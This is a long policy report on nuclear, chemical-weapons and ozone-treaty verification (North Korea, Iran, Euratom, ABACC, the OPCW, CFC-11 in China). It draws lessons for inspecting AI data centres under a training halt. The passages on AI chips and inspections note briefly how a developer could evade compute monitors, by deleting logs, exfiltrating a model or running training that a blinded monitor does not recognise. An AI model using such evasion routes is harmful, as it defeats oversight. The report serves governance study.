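North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. In its first report, that May, it said it had separated plutonium from reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the equipment, the plutonium and the waste.

The samples contradicted the report within months. One isotope of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when the separation happened. The IAEA's analysis pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, so North Korea had probably produced more plutonium than it had reported.

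American satellite images showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared waste. In February 1993, nine months after the first report, the IAEA formally demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's governing board found it in breach of its agreement on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council.

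The inspectors exposed a false report in less than a year, but could not enter the two sites or determine how much plutonium North Korea had. The country suspended its withdrawal and froze its main reactor under a 1994 deal with the United States. It expelled the remaining inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

### South Korea: experiments the government reported itself

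In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched uranium with lasers in early 2000 without declaring it. The experiments produced only about 0.2 grams, enriched to 10% on average, but a tiny part reached 77%, not far below weapons grade. South Korea also disclosed an undeclared 1982 experiment in which scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium.

The South Korean government said that its scientists had done the laser work without its knowledge, and that it had learned of the work while preparing its first report under a stricter agreement, the Additional Protocol, which had just come into force. But the IAEA had already found plutonium traces that did not match South Korea's reports and had asked to visit laser laboratories, so the disclosure wasn't entirely spontaneous. The uranium experiments came to light after four and a half years, and the plutonium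 experiments after 22 years.

The IAEA's inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. In November 2004 the agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council. This leniency may have encouraged honesty, but critics could fairly ask whether a rival of the United States would have been treated the same way.

The South Korean government may not have known what was happening in its own laboratory. A government could likewise sincerely report that its companies had stopped training AI while a few engineers continued.

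### What inspectors may ask for under the Additional Protocol

After Iraq, the IAEA tried to learn more about activities that countries had not reported. It could already demand special inspections of undeclared places, as it did in North Korea, but it seldom knew which places to inspect. In the 1990s it began to use satellite images, environmental samples and intelligence from member states more. It also needed new legal rights, and in 1997 its board approved a model Additional Protocol, which each country can add to its existing safeguards agreement.

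A country that accepts the protocol has to report much more than its nuclear material. The reports cover:

- research on making or processing nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material
- uranium mines
- factories that make specialised equipment, such as parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium
- exports of that equipment
- the use of every building on a nuclear site

IAEA inspectors can ask to enter any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory look for particles of uranium or plutonium, which may remain for years after the work has ended. They can also ask to take samples at other places they choose, including places the country has never reported. Under rules for managed access, the host can protect trade secrets, for instance by covering a display or agreeing a route through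 a building, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA chooses the locations, whereas a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty begins with a demand from another member country.

At the end of 2025 the protocol was in force in 144 countries, but no country has to accept it. If a country has only the older agreement, IAEA inspectors can conclude only that its declared material remained in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force, they may eventually be able to conclude that all its material did, including anything the country might have hidden.

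In its report for 2025, the IAEA drew this broader conclusion for 75 countries. It was still evaluating 63 others that had the protocol, according to the EU's statement to the governing board. Sada El-Balad reports that the IAEA reached the narrower conclusion for these 63 and for 32 countries without the protocol. It drew no conclusion for 11 countries with little or no nuclear activity, whose outdated agreements limit what it can check. Countries can lack a conclusion without being accused of wrongdoing. The EU noted, for example, that inspectors could not reach the broader conclusion for Ukraine because of conditions beyond its government's control.

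In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found that inspectors had repeatedly missed undeclared sites under the older agreement alone, but he found no known major failure where both agreements were in force. The newer system's record is encouraging, but the countries that accept it may be those with the least to hide, and the record leaves out any violations that remain secret.

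### Iran since June 2025

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. Inspectors could no longer visit the workshops where it made and assembled centrifuges, but they kept inspecting its declared nuclear facilities. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because it had failed for years to cooperate over undeclared material and sites. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June.

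The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff for their safety by the end of June. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran complained that the IAEA had not condemned the attacks and cited the safety of its sites, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA replied that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

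Inspectors returned to many undamaged facilities later in 2025. Iran and the IAEA agreed on inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking Iran for regular reports on its uranium. The IAEA (2026) told its board in March that Iran had still allowed visits to undamaged sites until the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran provided no reports on, or access to, the facilities bombed in June 2025.

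By June 2026 the IAEA had regained access to only one site, the Bushehr power station, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Its inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but had seen no other facility by 13 November, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA suggested that Iran let inspectors back gradually. Two days later an Iranian deputy foreign minister said that they could not visit damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* ("Grossi rules out confirming that Iran's nuclear programme is peaceful without inspectors"). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses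 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% when the first attacks began, and inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors no longer know how much is left or where all of it is. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that he saw no signs that Iran was repairing or rebuilding the damaged facilities.

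Satellites have only partly replaced the visits. In February 2026 the IAEA saw in satellite images that vehicles were moving regularly around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what they were carrying. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan before the attacks, but the IAEA cancelled its first visit in June 2025 and still does not know exactly where the plant is. A declaration is therefore of limited use until inspectors have seen the site.

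The IAEA cannot force Iran to open its sites. On 9 September 2026, 15 months after finding Iran in breach, the agency's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto action in the Council, so the Council is unlikely to do much (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). IAEA chief Grossi asked for immediate access at a Council meeting in October (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026), but Iran had not granted it by the board's November meeting.

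Iran's refusal does not prove that it is building a bomb, and its fear of further attacks is understandable, but the IAEA cannot accept that fear in place of evidence. Because declared nuclear facilities were bombed, governments that feel threatened may be reluctant to give AI inspectors a list of their data centres, even though the attackers probably did not need the IAEA's list to find the nuclear sites.

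### Euratom and its power over companies

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which dates from 1957, has more power over companies than the IAEA does. Nuclear operators in the European Union send their accounts directly to the European Commission, which runs the system. The Commission's inspectors can enter plants in every member country, including France's civil plants, and have access to the people and records they need. If a company refuses, the Commission can ask the EU's Court of Justice for an order.

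The Commission can also itself punish a company by warning it, withdrawing its nuclear material or putting it under outside management for up to four months. In 1990 it put Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a company in Germany, under outside management for mistakenly shipping nuclear material to the United States. Euratom's rules do not cover material for military use, so its inspectors cannot check the French weapons programme.

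IAEA and Euratom inspectors work together in EU countries without nuclear weapons. They share equipment and some inspections, but the IAEA draws its own conclusions. This makes the findings more convincing to outsiders, who might suspect a European body of protecting European industry.

Euratom is an interesting model for AI because one body can both enter sites across borders and punish companies directly. The EU AI Act lets the Commission fine developers but gives it no comparable right to enter their data centres. Euratom's system depends on its member countries sharing a court and having given up some of their authority to common institutions, an arrangement the United States and China don't have.

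### Brazilian and Argentine inspectors

Brazil and Argentina came closer to the situation of two rivals. Under military governments in the 1970s, neither had joined the NPT, and both kept their nuclear programmes outside full international inspection. Each worried that the other might build a bomb. In the 1980s their civilian presidents began visiting each other's previously secret plants, and in 1991 the two countries set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

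ABACC, an agency that Argentina and Brazil jointly control, sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Each inspector comes from the country with the most reason to worry about cheating. Most are specialists whom the two governments lend to ABACC for individual missions. They know the technology and can recognise something suspicious, and their own government will learn whether they trust what they saw.

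The IAEA joined the arrangement through a four-party agreement in December 1991. Its inspectors visit the same plants and must be able to reach their own conclusions. Without them, other countries might have wondered whether Brazil and Argentina were covering for each other.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to work around commercial secrets. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant, saying it wanted to protect its technology. After months of argument, the IAEA accepted a compromise in which inspectors could see the pipes and measure what entered and left, but could not see the centrifuges. A similar compromise might let AI inspectors check a data centre's connections and power use without reading the company's code, if these measurements were reliable enough.

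ABACC has worked for more than thirty years, though Brazil and Argentina both declined for decades to adopt the Additional Protocol. The two countries had already begun to trust each other when they created ABACC. Both had recently returned to civilian government, and neither had built a bomb. The case is good evidence that mutual inspection can preserve trust between former rivals, but weaker evidence that it can create trust between governments that still expect each other to cheat.

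The United States and the Soviet Union provide a harder test. From the late 1980s, under treaties limiting their missiles, each reported the number and location of its own weapons and let the other's officials inspect them. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of these arrangements either. But inspections under the last of the treaties, New START, paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty, which never included China, expired in February 2026.

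### Where AI chips resemble nuclear material, and where they differ

Like nuclear material, AI chips have both permitted and forbidden uses, and private companies hold many of them alongside secrets they want to protect. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, just as few countries can enrich uranium. Advocates of an "IAEA for AI" have cited these similarities.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. Suppose a data centre opens the year with 20,000 chips, receives 3,000 and retires 500, and inspectors then count 22,460. The same formula gives 40 chips unaccounted for. Measurement error can't explain the gap, and inspectors can use serial numbers to identify the missing chips. Staff may have thrown away broken chips without recording it, but the operator would have to account for each one.

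The opening stock of AI chips would be harder to establish, because millions are already in use and smugglers have moved some of them through false companies. The IAEA faced a similar task in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after years of secretly enriching uranium. Inspectors compared old operating records with the uranium that remained. In 1993 the government revealed that it had built six bombs and dismantled them before joining, and the IAEA then examined the weapons programme too. The government's decision to cooperate helped the inspectors.

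Inspectors who find all the plutonium in sealed containers know that nobody is making a bomb out of it, but chips in a sealed rack might still be training a model. No method for checking what chips are computing is as mature as weighing and sampling plutonium.

A computation also leaves less physical evidence than nuclear work. Inspectors can detect uranium work from swabs years later, and they used americium to work out when North Korea had separated its plutonium. A developer can delete its computing logs and move the finished model to a pocket-sized disk. Inspectors who arrived a month after a secret run might find the same chips in the same racks, doing permitted work.

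AI inspectors would also have less time. The IAEA's goal of detecting diverted highly enriched uranium within one month would be too slow for a training run that 10,000 H100s could finish in two or three weeks. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not changed much since the IAEA set its limits, but better chips and methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its limits regularly, and its members would have to agree to each revision.

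Baker argues that verifying limits on large training runs could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if developers first build secure and affordable ways to check chips without revealing their owners' secrets. He roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than the cost countries accepted for nuclear material. These conclusions depend on chips with built-in checking mechanisms, which inspectors do not yet have. He also notes that governments currently give AI security a relatively low priority, so they may be less willing to accept the cost.

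He also suggests beginning with a limited system that countries can expand quickly. The IAEA first inspected a few research reactors, and its powers grew over the following decades. Each of the strongest nuclear systems replaced a weaker one. But governments strengthened the nuclear system only after Iraq had nearly succeeded in building a nuclear weapon, and they might not get a similar warning with AI.

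Copying the NPT's membership rules would be a mistake for an AI halt. The treaty exempts the five countries it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states from full inspection, and they let the IAEA check only selected civil facilities, from which they can withdraw material. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers, so inspectors would need their strongest rights there.

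## Chemical weapons inspections at private factories

International inspectors checking AI developers would have to enter private companies, as chemical weapons inspectors have done since 1997. Chemical weapons inspectors visit factories that make pesticides, plastics or medicines, few of which have ever had anything to do with weapons. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their authority comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty with 193 members that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons.

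The Convention's central ban treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose, as Jonathan Tucker explains in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a raw material for mustard gas. Like nuclear inspectors, the OPCW's teams therefore have to judge how the owner uses a lawful material.

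### From the company's report to the inspector's visit

Every member government must set up a national authority, an office that deals with the OPCW. Companies that handle certain chemicals above set amounts report to this office, which combines their figures into a national declaration. In the United Kingdom, the office belongs to the energy department, DESNZ, and gets its powers from a 1996 act of parliament. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end, and forecasts for most listed chemicals are due at least 60 days before the new year begins.

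The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers warfare agents such as sarin, which have almost no commercial use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with small commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Countries must also declare any plant that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals, because it might be able to switch to weapons. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in nerve and blister agents.

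The OPCW then chooses which plants to visit. For lower-risk plants, it uses software that weighs geography and the characteristics of each site. The host government normally gets five days' notice of these visits, which last up to 24 hours. For Schedule 2 plants, the notice is two days and inspectors may stay for up to four days.

Officials from the national authority escort the team. Inspectors tour the plant, read its records and check whether they match the declaration. Before the inspectors leave, the team leader and a national official sign the preliminary findings. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention tells companies that the final report arrives within ten days, so that the government can comment.

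### How many plants get a visit

By November 2006, 77 countries had declared 5,225 plants that made only unlisted chemicals, more than five times the number of plants handling listed ones. Some declared plants are too small for inspection, and roughly 5,000 have been open to inspectors in recent years.

The OPCW used to inspect 241 industrial sites a year, a figure that Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015) also gives. It planned 200 visits in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 to plants that make unlisted chemicals. At 200 visits a year, the average plant would be inspected once every 25 years. If a government made weapons at one declared plant, inspectors choosing plants at random would have a 4% chance of visiting it in any year.

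Inspectors can improve those odds by concentrating on the riskiest sites. Tucker cites an estimate that 10 to 15% of the plants making unlisted chemicals have flexible equipment that could produce warfare agents or their ingredients. That is about 520 to 780 plants, based on the 2006 figures. At 130 visits a year, inspectors could cover them in four to six years.

The Convention also limits the routine visits a country must accept at its lower-risk plants to 20 a year, or to three plus 5% of the number of declared plants if that is lower. A country with 100 such plants must accept at most eight visits a year, enough to cover 8% of them, while a country with 1,000 must accept at most 20, enough to cover 2%. A similar cap in an AI treaty would favour the United States and China, which have the most large data centres. However, there are far fewer large data centres than chemical plants, so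 inspectors could visit every one of them often.

### What inspectors may see

Companies worry that inspectors will learn their trade secrets, so hosts can use managed access to limit what inspectors see, as in nuclear inspections.

The OPCW also applies this principle to chemical samples. Inspectors use an instrument that produces a kind of fingerprint for each compound. In what Tucker calls blinded mode, the software compares the fingerprints with a library of about 2,000 scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, and reports only the matches. Inspectors can learn that a sample contains a sarin ingredient, for instance, without learning the recipe for the company's new pesticide.

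Blinded software can't find a weapon that is missing from its library, so a government that wants to cheat has a reason to develop a new one. A data centre monitor that reported only known patterns of training would have the same weakness. In a challenge inspection over a suspected new agent, inspectors could insist on seeing the full results. If the host refused, the inspectors would report that it had prevented them from doing their job.

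In the early years, hosts used confidentiality to restrict inspectors further. Tucker writes in the 2001 assessment *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that host officials could copy everything in an inspector's notebook, laptop and camera before the inspector left. American officials drew the boundaries of plants so narrowly that inspectors could not confirm the absence of banned chemicals. The companies were generally willing to compromise, but government officials were not. An AI developer might likewise accept more access than its government wanted to allow.

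### The American law of 1998

The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* sets out how foreign inspectors enter an American factory. The State Department, as the national authority, must authorise every inspection. It gives the owner written notice with the inspectors' names and the reason for choosing the site. For a routine inspection, it does this within six hours of hearing from the OPCW if possible.

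The owner can refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant, which the judge must issue promptly if the government shows that the treaty covers the plant, that the OPCW chose it properly and that the visit stays within the treaty's limits. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion might not meet that standard.

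An agent of the Federal Bureau of Investigation accompanies each team. The Act bars staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies from joining, which reassures companies that a chemical weapons visit won't turn into a pollution case. Inspectors can't examine financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it. An AI treaty would have to explicitly require access to research data, since code and experiment records would be among the best evidence of whether training had stopped.

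Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day, and anyone who does so knowingly can go to prison for up to a year. The Act also lets a company claim compensation from the US government if an inspector leaks its trade secrets, and the inspector could face up to five years in prison.

Two provisions let the United States limit an inspection even when the company cooperates. The President may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a power still in the U.S. Code, and no sample may leave the country for analysis.

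The ban on exporting samples matters most when a result is in doubt. The Convention lets inspectors send parts of a disputed sample to at least two OPCW-certified laboratories. The United States has certified laboratories, which could still analyze the sample. But a rival government might not trust an American laboratory's finding that an American factory had complied with the Convention.

### How other governments reacted

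The Convention doesn't allow members to exempt themselves from its articles through formal reservations. The U.S. Senate nevertheless claimed a constitutional right to make them when it approved ratification in April 1997, and made the sample ban a condition of approval. Supporters of these provisions wanted to protect national security and commercial secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003).

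In *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, the arms control analyst Amy Smithson warned against American exemptions from the chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules. She pointed out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the rules, and predicted that other countries would exploit the exemptions.

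Her prediction was partly right. Tucker reported in 2001 that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the provisions, and in 2007 that India and others had given themselves a legal right to keep samples inside their borders. The President's power to refuse inspections has had less visible effect, because nobody has yet demanded the kind it was mainly meant to stop.

Other governments also objected to American delay. The United States declared its chemical plants in May 2000, three years late. Until then, inspectors could not make routine visits to them, and European companies received more than their share of inspections. In 1999 European governments refused further industry inspections until the United States complied. Iran and others that were also late could point to the American example. In an AI halt, a government that was late with its declaration would similarly struggle to complain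 about others that were late.

### Syria's declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. It declared chemical weapons at 26 locations, according to the Associated Press (2026). In 2014 it handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries destroyed. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says inspectors appeared to have verified the end of the programme by 2016.

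Syria gave up real chemical weapons, but its declaration was incomplete. An OPCW team began questioning the declaration in 2014, and Syria amended it more than a dozen times as inspectors confronted officials with samples and inconsistencies. In April 2017, Syrian forces killed civilians with sarin in Khan Shaykhun, although the country had supposedly given up all its sarin.

OPCW members gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and answer the open questions. When it missed the deadline, they suspended its voting rights, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs. The inspectors could not make Syria do more. By February 2026 they had listed 26 problems with the original declaration and resolved only seven (OPCW, 2026). The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might have hidden or could not account for.

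The search changed after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, because the new government wanted to expose Assad's programme. By November 2025 inspectors had visited 19 sites, only four of which Assad's officials had declared, according to *Syria’s Unresolved Chemical Weapons Threat* from the Alma Center, an Israeli research organisation. Experts who had worked for the old government revealed another location in August 2025. Inspectors postponed visiting it because of security risks and asked the Syrians to guard the items there, the OPCW reported in April 2026.

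AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets in May 2026. Abdulghany, in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, puts the number at more than 70 and says inspectors also recovered sarin ingredients. According to the Army Times, some of the weapons were of the types Syrian forces used in Ghouta in 2013 and Khan Shaykhun in 2017. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 other sites may have had links to the programme.

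The inspectors had been right to doubt Syria's report, but finding these weapons took twelve years and a change of government. They needed cooperative officials, former insiders and documents, which Syria's UN ambassador put at more than 60,000 pages (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). Inspectors looking for a secret training run would depend even more on insiders, because computing leaves so little physical evidence.

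Even Syria's new government may be unable to give a full account. Its OPCW ambassador, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff's publication that he did not expect a "100-percent accurate declaration", partly because Israeli air strikes had complicated the search. By October Syria had regained its rights in the OPCW, and 42 munitions had been destroyed in August, according to the British FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

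### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

The Convention's main tool against hidden sites is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, whether or not the site has been declared. The request must name the country and the site and explain the suspected violation. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention's scope.

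The host gets at least 12 hours' warning before inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival. It can therefore have about five days to prepare. During the wait, inspectors can watch the exits and check departing vehicles. That may stop someone from removing nerve agent by lorry, but a developer could send a trained model out over the internet.

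No country is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention took effect in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called such a request "uncharted territory".

An optimistic explanation is that the threat of inspection alone deters cheating. This is hard to rule out, because nobody can count the violations that governments decided against. But the United States publicly accused Iran, Russia, China and Sudan of violations without requesting inspections, so some governments evidently held back for other reasons.

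Tucker thinks the risks discourage governments from requesting inspections in other countries. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its request. If it names the wrong building, inspectors find nothing and the accused government can claim innocence. The accused government can also retaliate by demanding access to a sensitive site in the accuser's country. A public accusation may also damage relations that private talks could preserve.

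The President's power to refuse inspections makes an American request more awkward, since the accused country could claim the same right. Tucker suggested in 2001 that President George W. Bush promise not to use this power. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a country must exhaust all consultations before requesting a challenge inspection, though the Convention does not require this. The longer countries go without requesting one, the more hostile the first request looks.

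Syria needs a further explanation, because its government had few Western allies and Western governments had accused it of using chemical weapons. The country was at war, and a 2013 OPCW decision had already given inspectors wider access there than the Convention normally provides. A challenge inspection would have added little unless Syria chose to cooperate.

Governments have also involved the OPCW in less confrontational ways. Ukraine asked it to independently investigate Russia's alleged use of chemical weapons, according to Arise News' *Ukraine Calls for Probe into Suspected Russian Use of Chemical Weapons*. Russia requested technical assistance over its own allegations against Ukraine, according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. These routes suit battlefield attacks, where investigators need samples and witnesses and may have no fixed site to inspect.

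AI rivals would probably worry most about retaliation and exposing intelligence. If Washington demanded entry to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could demand entry to an American one. Some proposed AI treaties would trigger certain inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

### Who compels, who vouches and who can block

The OPCW can't fine a company or force its way into a factory. It relies on the national authority and the courts for that, and an international team can then tell other governments what it found. This requires adequate national laws, which many members were slow to pass. By April 2006 only 69 countries had any legal prohibitions on chemical weapons, according to a United Nations committee that Tucker cites.

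Suppose a treaty on an AI training halt worked the same way, and inspectors chose a data centre in Texas. The State Department would notify the operator. If the operator refused, a judge could issue a warrant, and the inspectors would enter with an FBI escort. They might check the site's computing records with a program that reported only whether it had found training. Other governments would receive the result from a team that included no American officials, though they would still have to trust the records and the program.

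The penalty for refusing inspection would need to be much larger than in the chemical law. Under that law, a company that blocked inspectors for an entire 90-day halt would pay at most $2.25 million in civil penalties, which is about as weak a deterrent as the fines in the American state AI laws.

A government can obstruct the OPCW without openly refusing a visit, for example by not paying its contributions. The director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned in late 2026 that the OPCW might have to suspend some monitoring in 2027 because members had not paid. The United States owed most of its annual share of about €17 million.

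If the President refused the Texas inspection on national security grounds, the operator would not have broken the law. The inspectors could report only that the United States had kept them out. A rival government would then have to decide, with no evidence about what the chips were doing, whether the refusal justified restarting its own training.

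## The worldwide ban on CFC-11 and the production nobody reported

CFC-11 is an industrial gas that damages the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used it mainly to form the bubbles in insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country has joined, production had to end everywhere by 2010, apart from small exemptions. The ban is the closest past example of a worldwide halt that relied on national self-reports. Governments reported that production had stopped, but measurements of the air later showed that somebody was still making the gas.

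### What governments reported

Each year, every member of the Protocol reports to the treaty's secretariat how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported. The figures are due by 30 September of the following year, so the secretariat may not learn of production in January until 20 months later. Members must also license imports and exports, but they only have to report that a licensing system exists. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that investigates environmental crime, writes in its *EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) that nobody independently checks whether the system works.

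Developing countries had more time than rich ones to stop producing CFCs, and received money from a Multilateral Fund that rich countries finance. *Chilling News*, by the American environmental group NRDC, says that developed countries reported an end to CFC production by 1997 and developing countries by 2007. World Bank records show that Chinese production fell from 50,351 tonnes in 1997 to zero, with each gas weighted by the harm it does to ozone.

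Unlike the IAEA and OPCW, the Protocol has no inspectors with a right to enter factories. The nearest equivalent was verification tied to funding. The World Bank managed the project that closed China's declared CFC plants (World Bank, 2014). According to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014), the Fund paid China only for verified yearly cuts in HCFCs, less harmful substitutes that countries are now phasing out too.

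Checks on declared plants would not uncover a hidden workshop, and could even give a misleading picture of progress. The World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018) says the Bank independently verified a fall in HCFCs in an earlier project that included foam makers. In the same years, some Chinese foam makers were secretly using CFC-11 instead, so part of the verified fall may have come from makers going back to the older, banned gas.

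### The gas that should have been disappearing

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) samples air at remote sites around the world. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used NOAA's records to show that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell about half as fast from 2015 to 2017 as from 2002 to 2012.

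Some emissions were normal, because old foam and cooling equipment still held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008 and leaked it slowly. Scientists had to estimate total emissions and decide whether these leaks could explain them.

A simplified version of their calculation starts with the average time CFC-11 lasts before chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy it, about 57.5 years. Around 2016 the air contained about 230 parts per trillion, so without new emissions the amount should have fallen by about 230 ÷ 57.5 = 4 parts per trillion a year. It fell by only 1, so emissions must have replaced the other 3. One part per trillion throughout the atmosphere weighs roughly 24,000 tonnes, which puts emissions at about 72,000 tonnes a year.

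Using a fuller model, the scientists estimated CFC-11 emissions at 67,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, up from 54,000 ± 3,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. Changes in air circulation could explain up to half of it.

Other evidence pointed to eastern Asia as the source. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres grew by 50%, which suggested that the emissions came from the north. After 2012, autumn air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii that had more CFC-11 also began to have more of other industrial gases. Wind records showed that this air had come from eastern Asia.

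Montzka and colleagues also considered explanations other than new production. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from their foam, but this should have raised emissions first in developed countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Without new production, the share of the old stock that leaked each year would have had to double in 15 years. New, unreported production was a more likely cause.

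### Tracing the emissions to eastern China

Measurements in Hawaii are taken too far from Asia to show which country was responsible. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used data from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. CFC-11 concentrations there jump when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used weather records to simulate how the gas would travel, then looked for the pattern of emissions that best matched the jumps.

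Researchers estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The increase from eastern mainland China accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest, because the two monitoring stations used for the estimate reliably cover only the eastern part of China, and many other regions have no station near enough to detect their emissions.

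China's environment ministry disputed the result. A spokesman said earlier government investigations had found no large-scale illegal use of CFC-11 in foam, according to Caixin Global's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). A body under the ministry called significant use in China "impossible", Hou reported in *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (2019).

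### Campaigners and reporters in the foam industry

By then, outsiders had already found companies that admitted using the gas. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *We trace massive emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical to China* describes evidence from 18 companies in ten provinces. The campaign group's investigators bought samples online and had them tested. In June 2018 the United Nations' environment programme said that investigations by the group and the New York Times pointed to eight factories (UN Environment, 2018).

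The companies had done little to hide it from customers. Some companies told the campaigners that at least 70% of China's insulating products contained the gas, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The atmosphere is not following protocol*. That figure was a trade estimate, not a measurement.

Foam makers probably went back to CFC-11 to save money. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, reports the campaigners' theory that stricter building standards in 2012 and the phase-out of a legal substitute from 2013 drove up prices. Most foam makers were small or medium-sized, which made the industry hard to supervise.

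At a treaty meeting in July 2018, Chinese delegates condemned the campaigners' report as "baseless accusations" and criticised its sources. Officials had followed up on 19 companies and found no evidence against nine. They were still investigating nine others and waiting for test results on the last. But in November, China's delegates told the other members that the country's monitoring system for these chemicals was "extremely weak".

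### What China found

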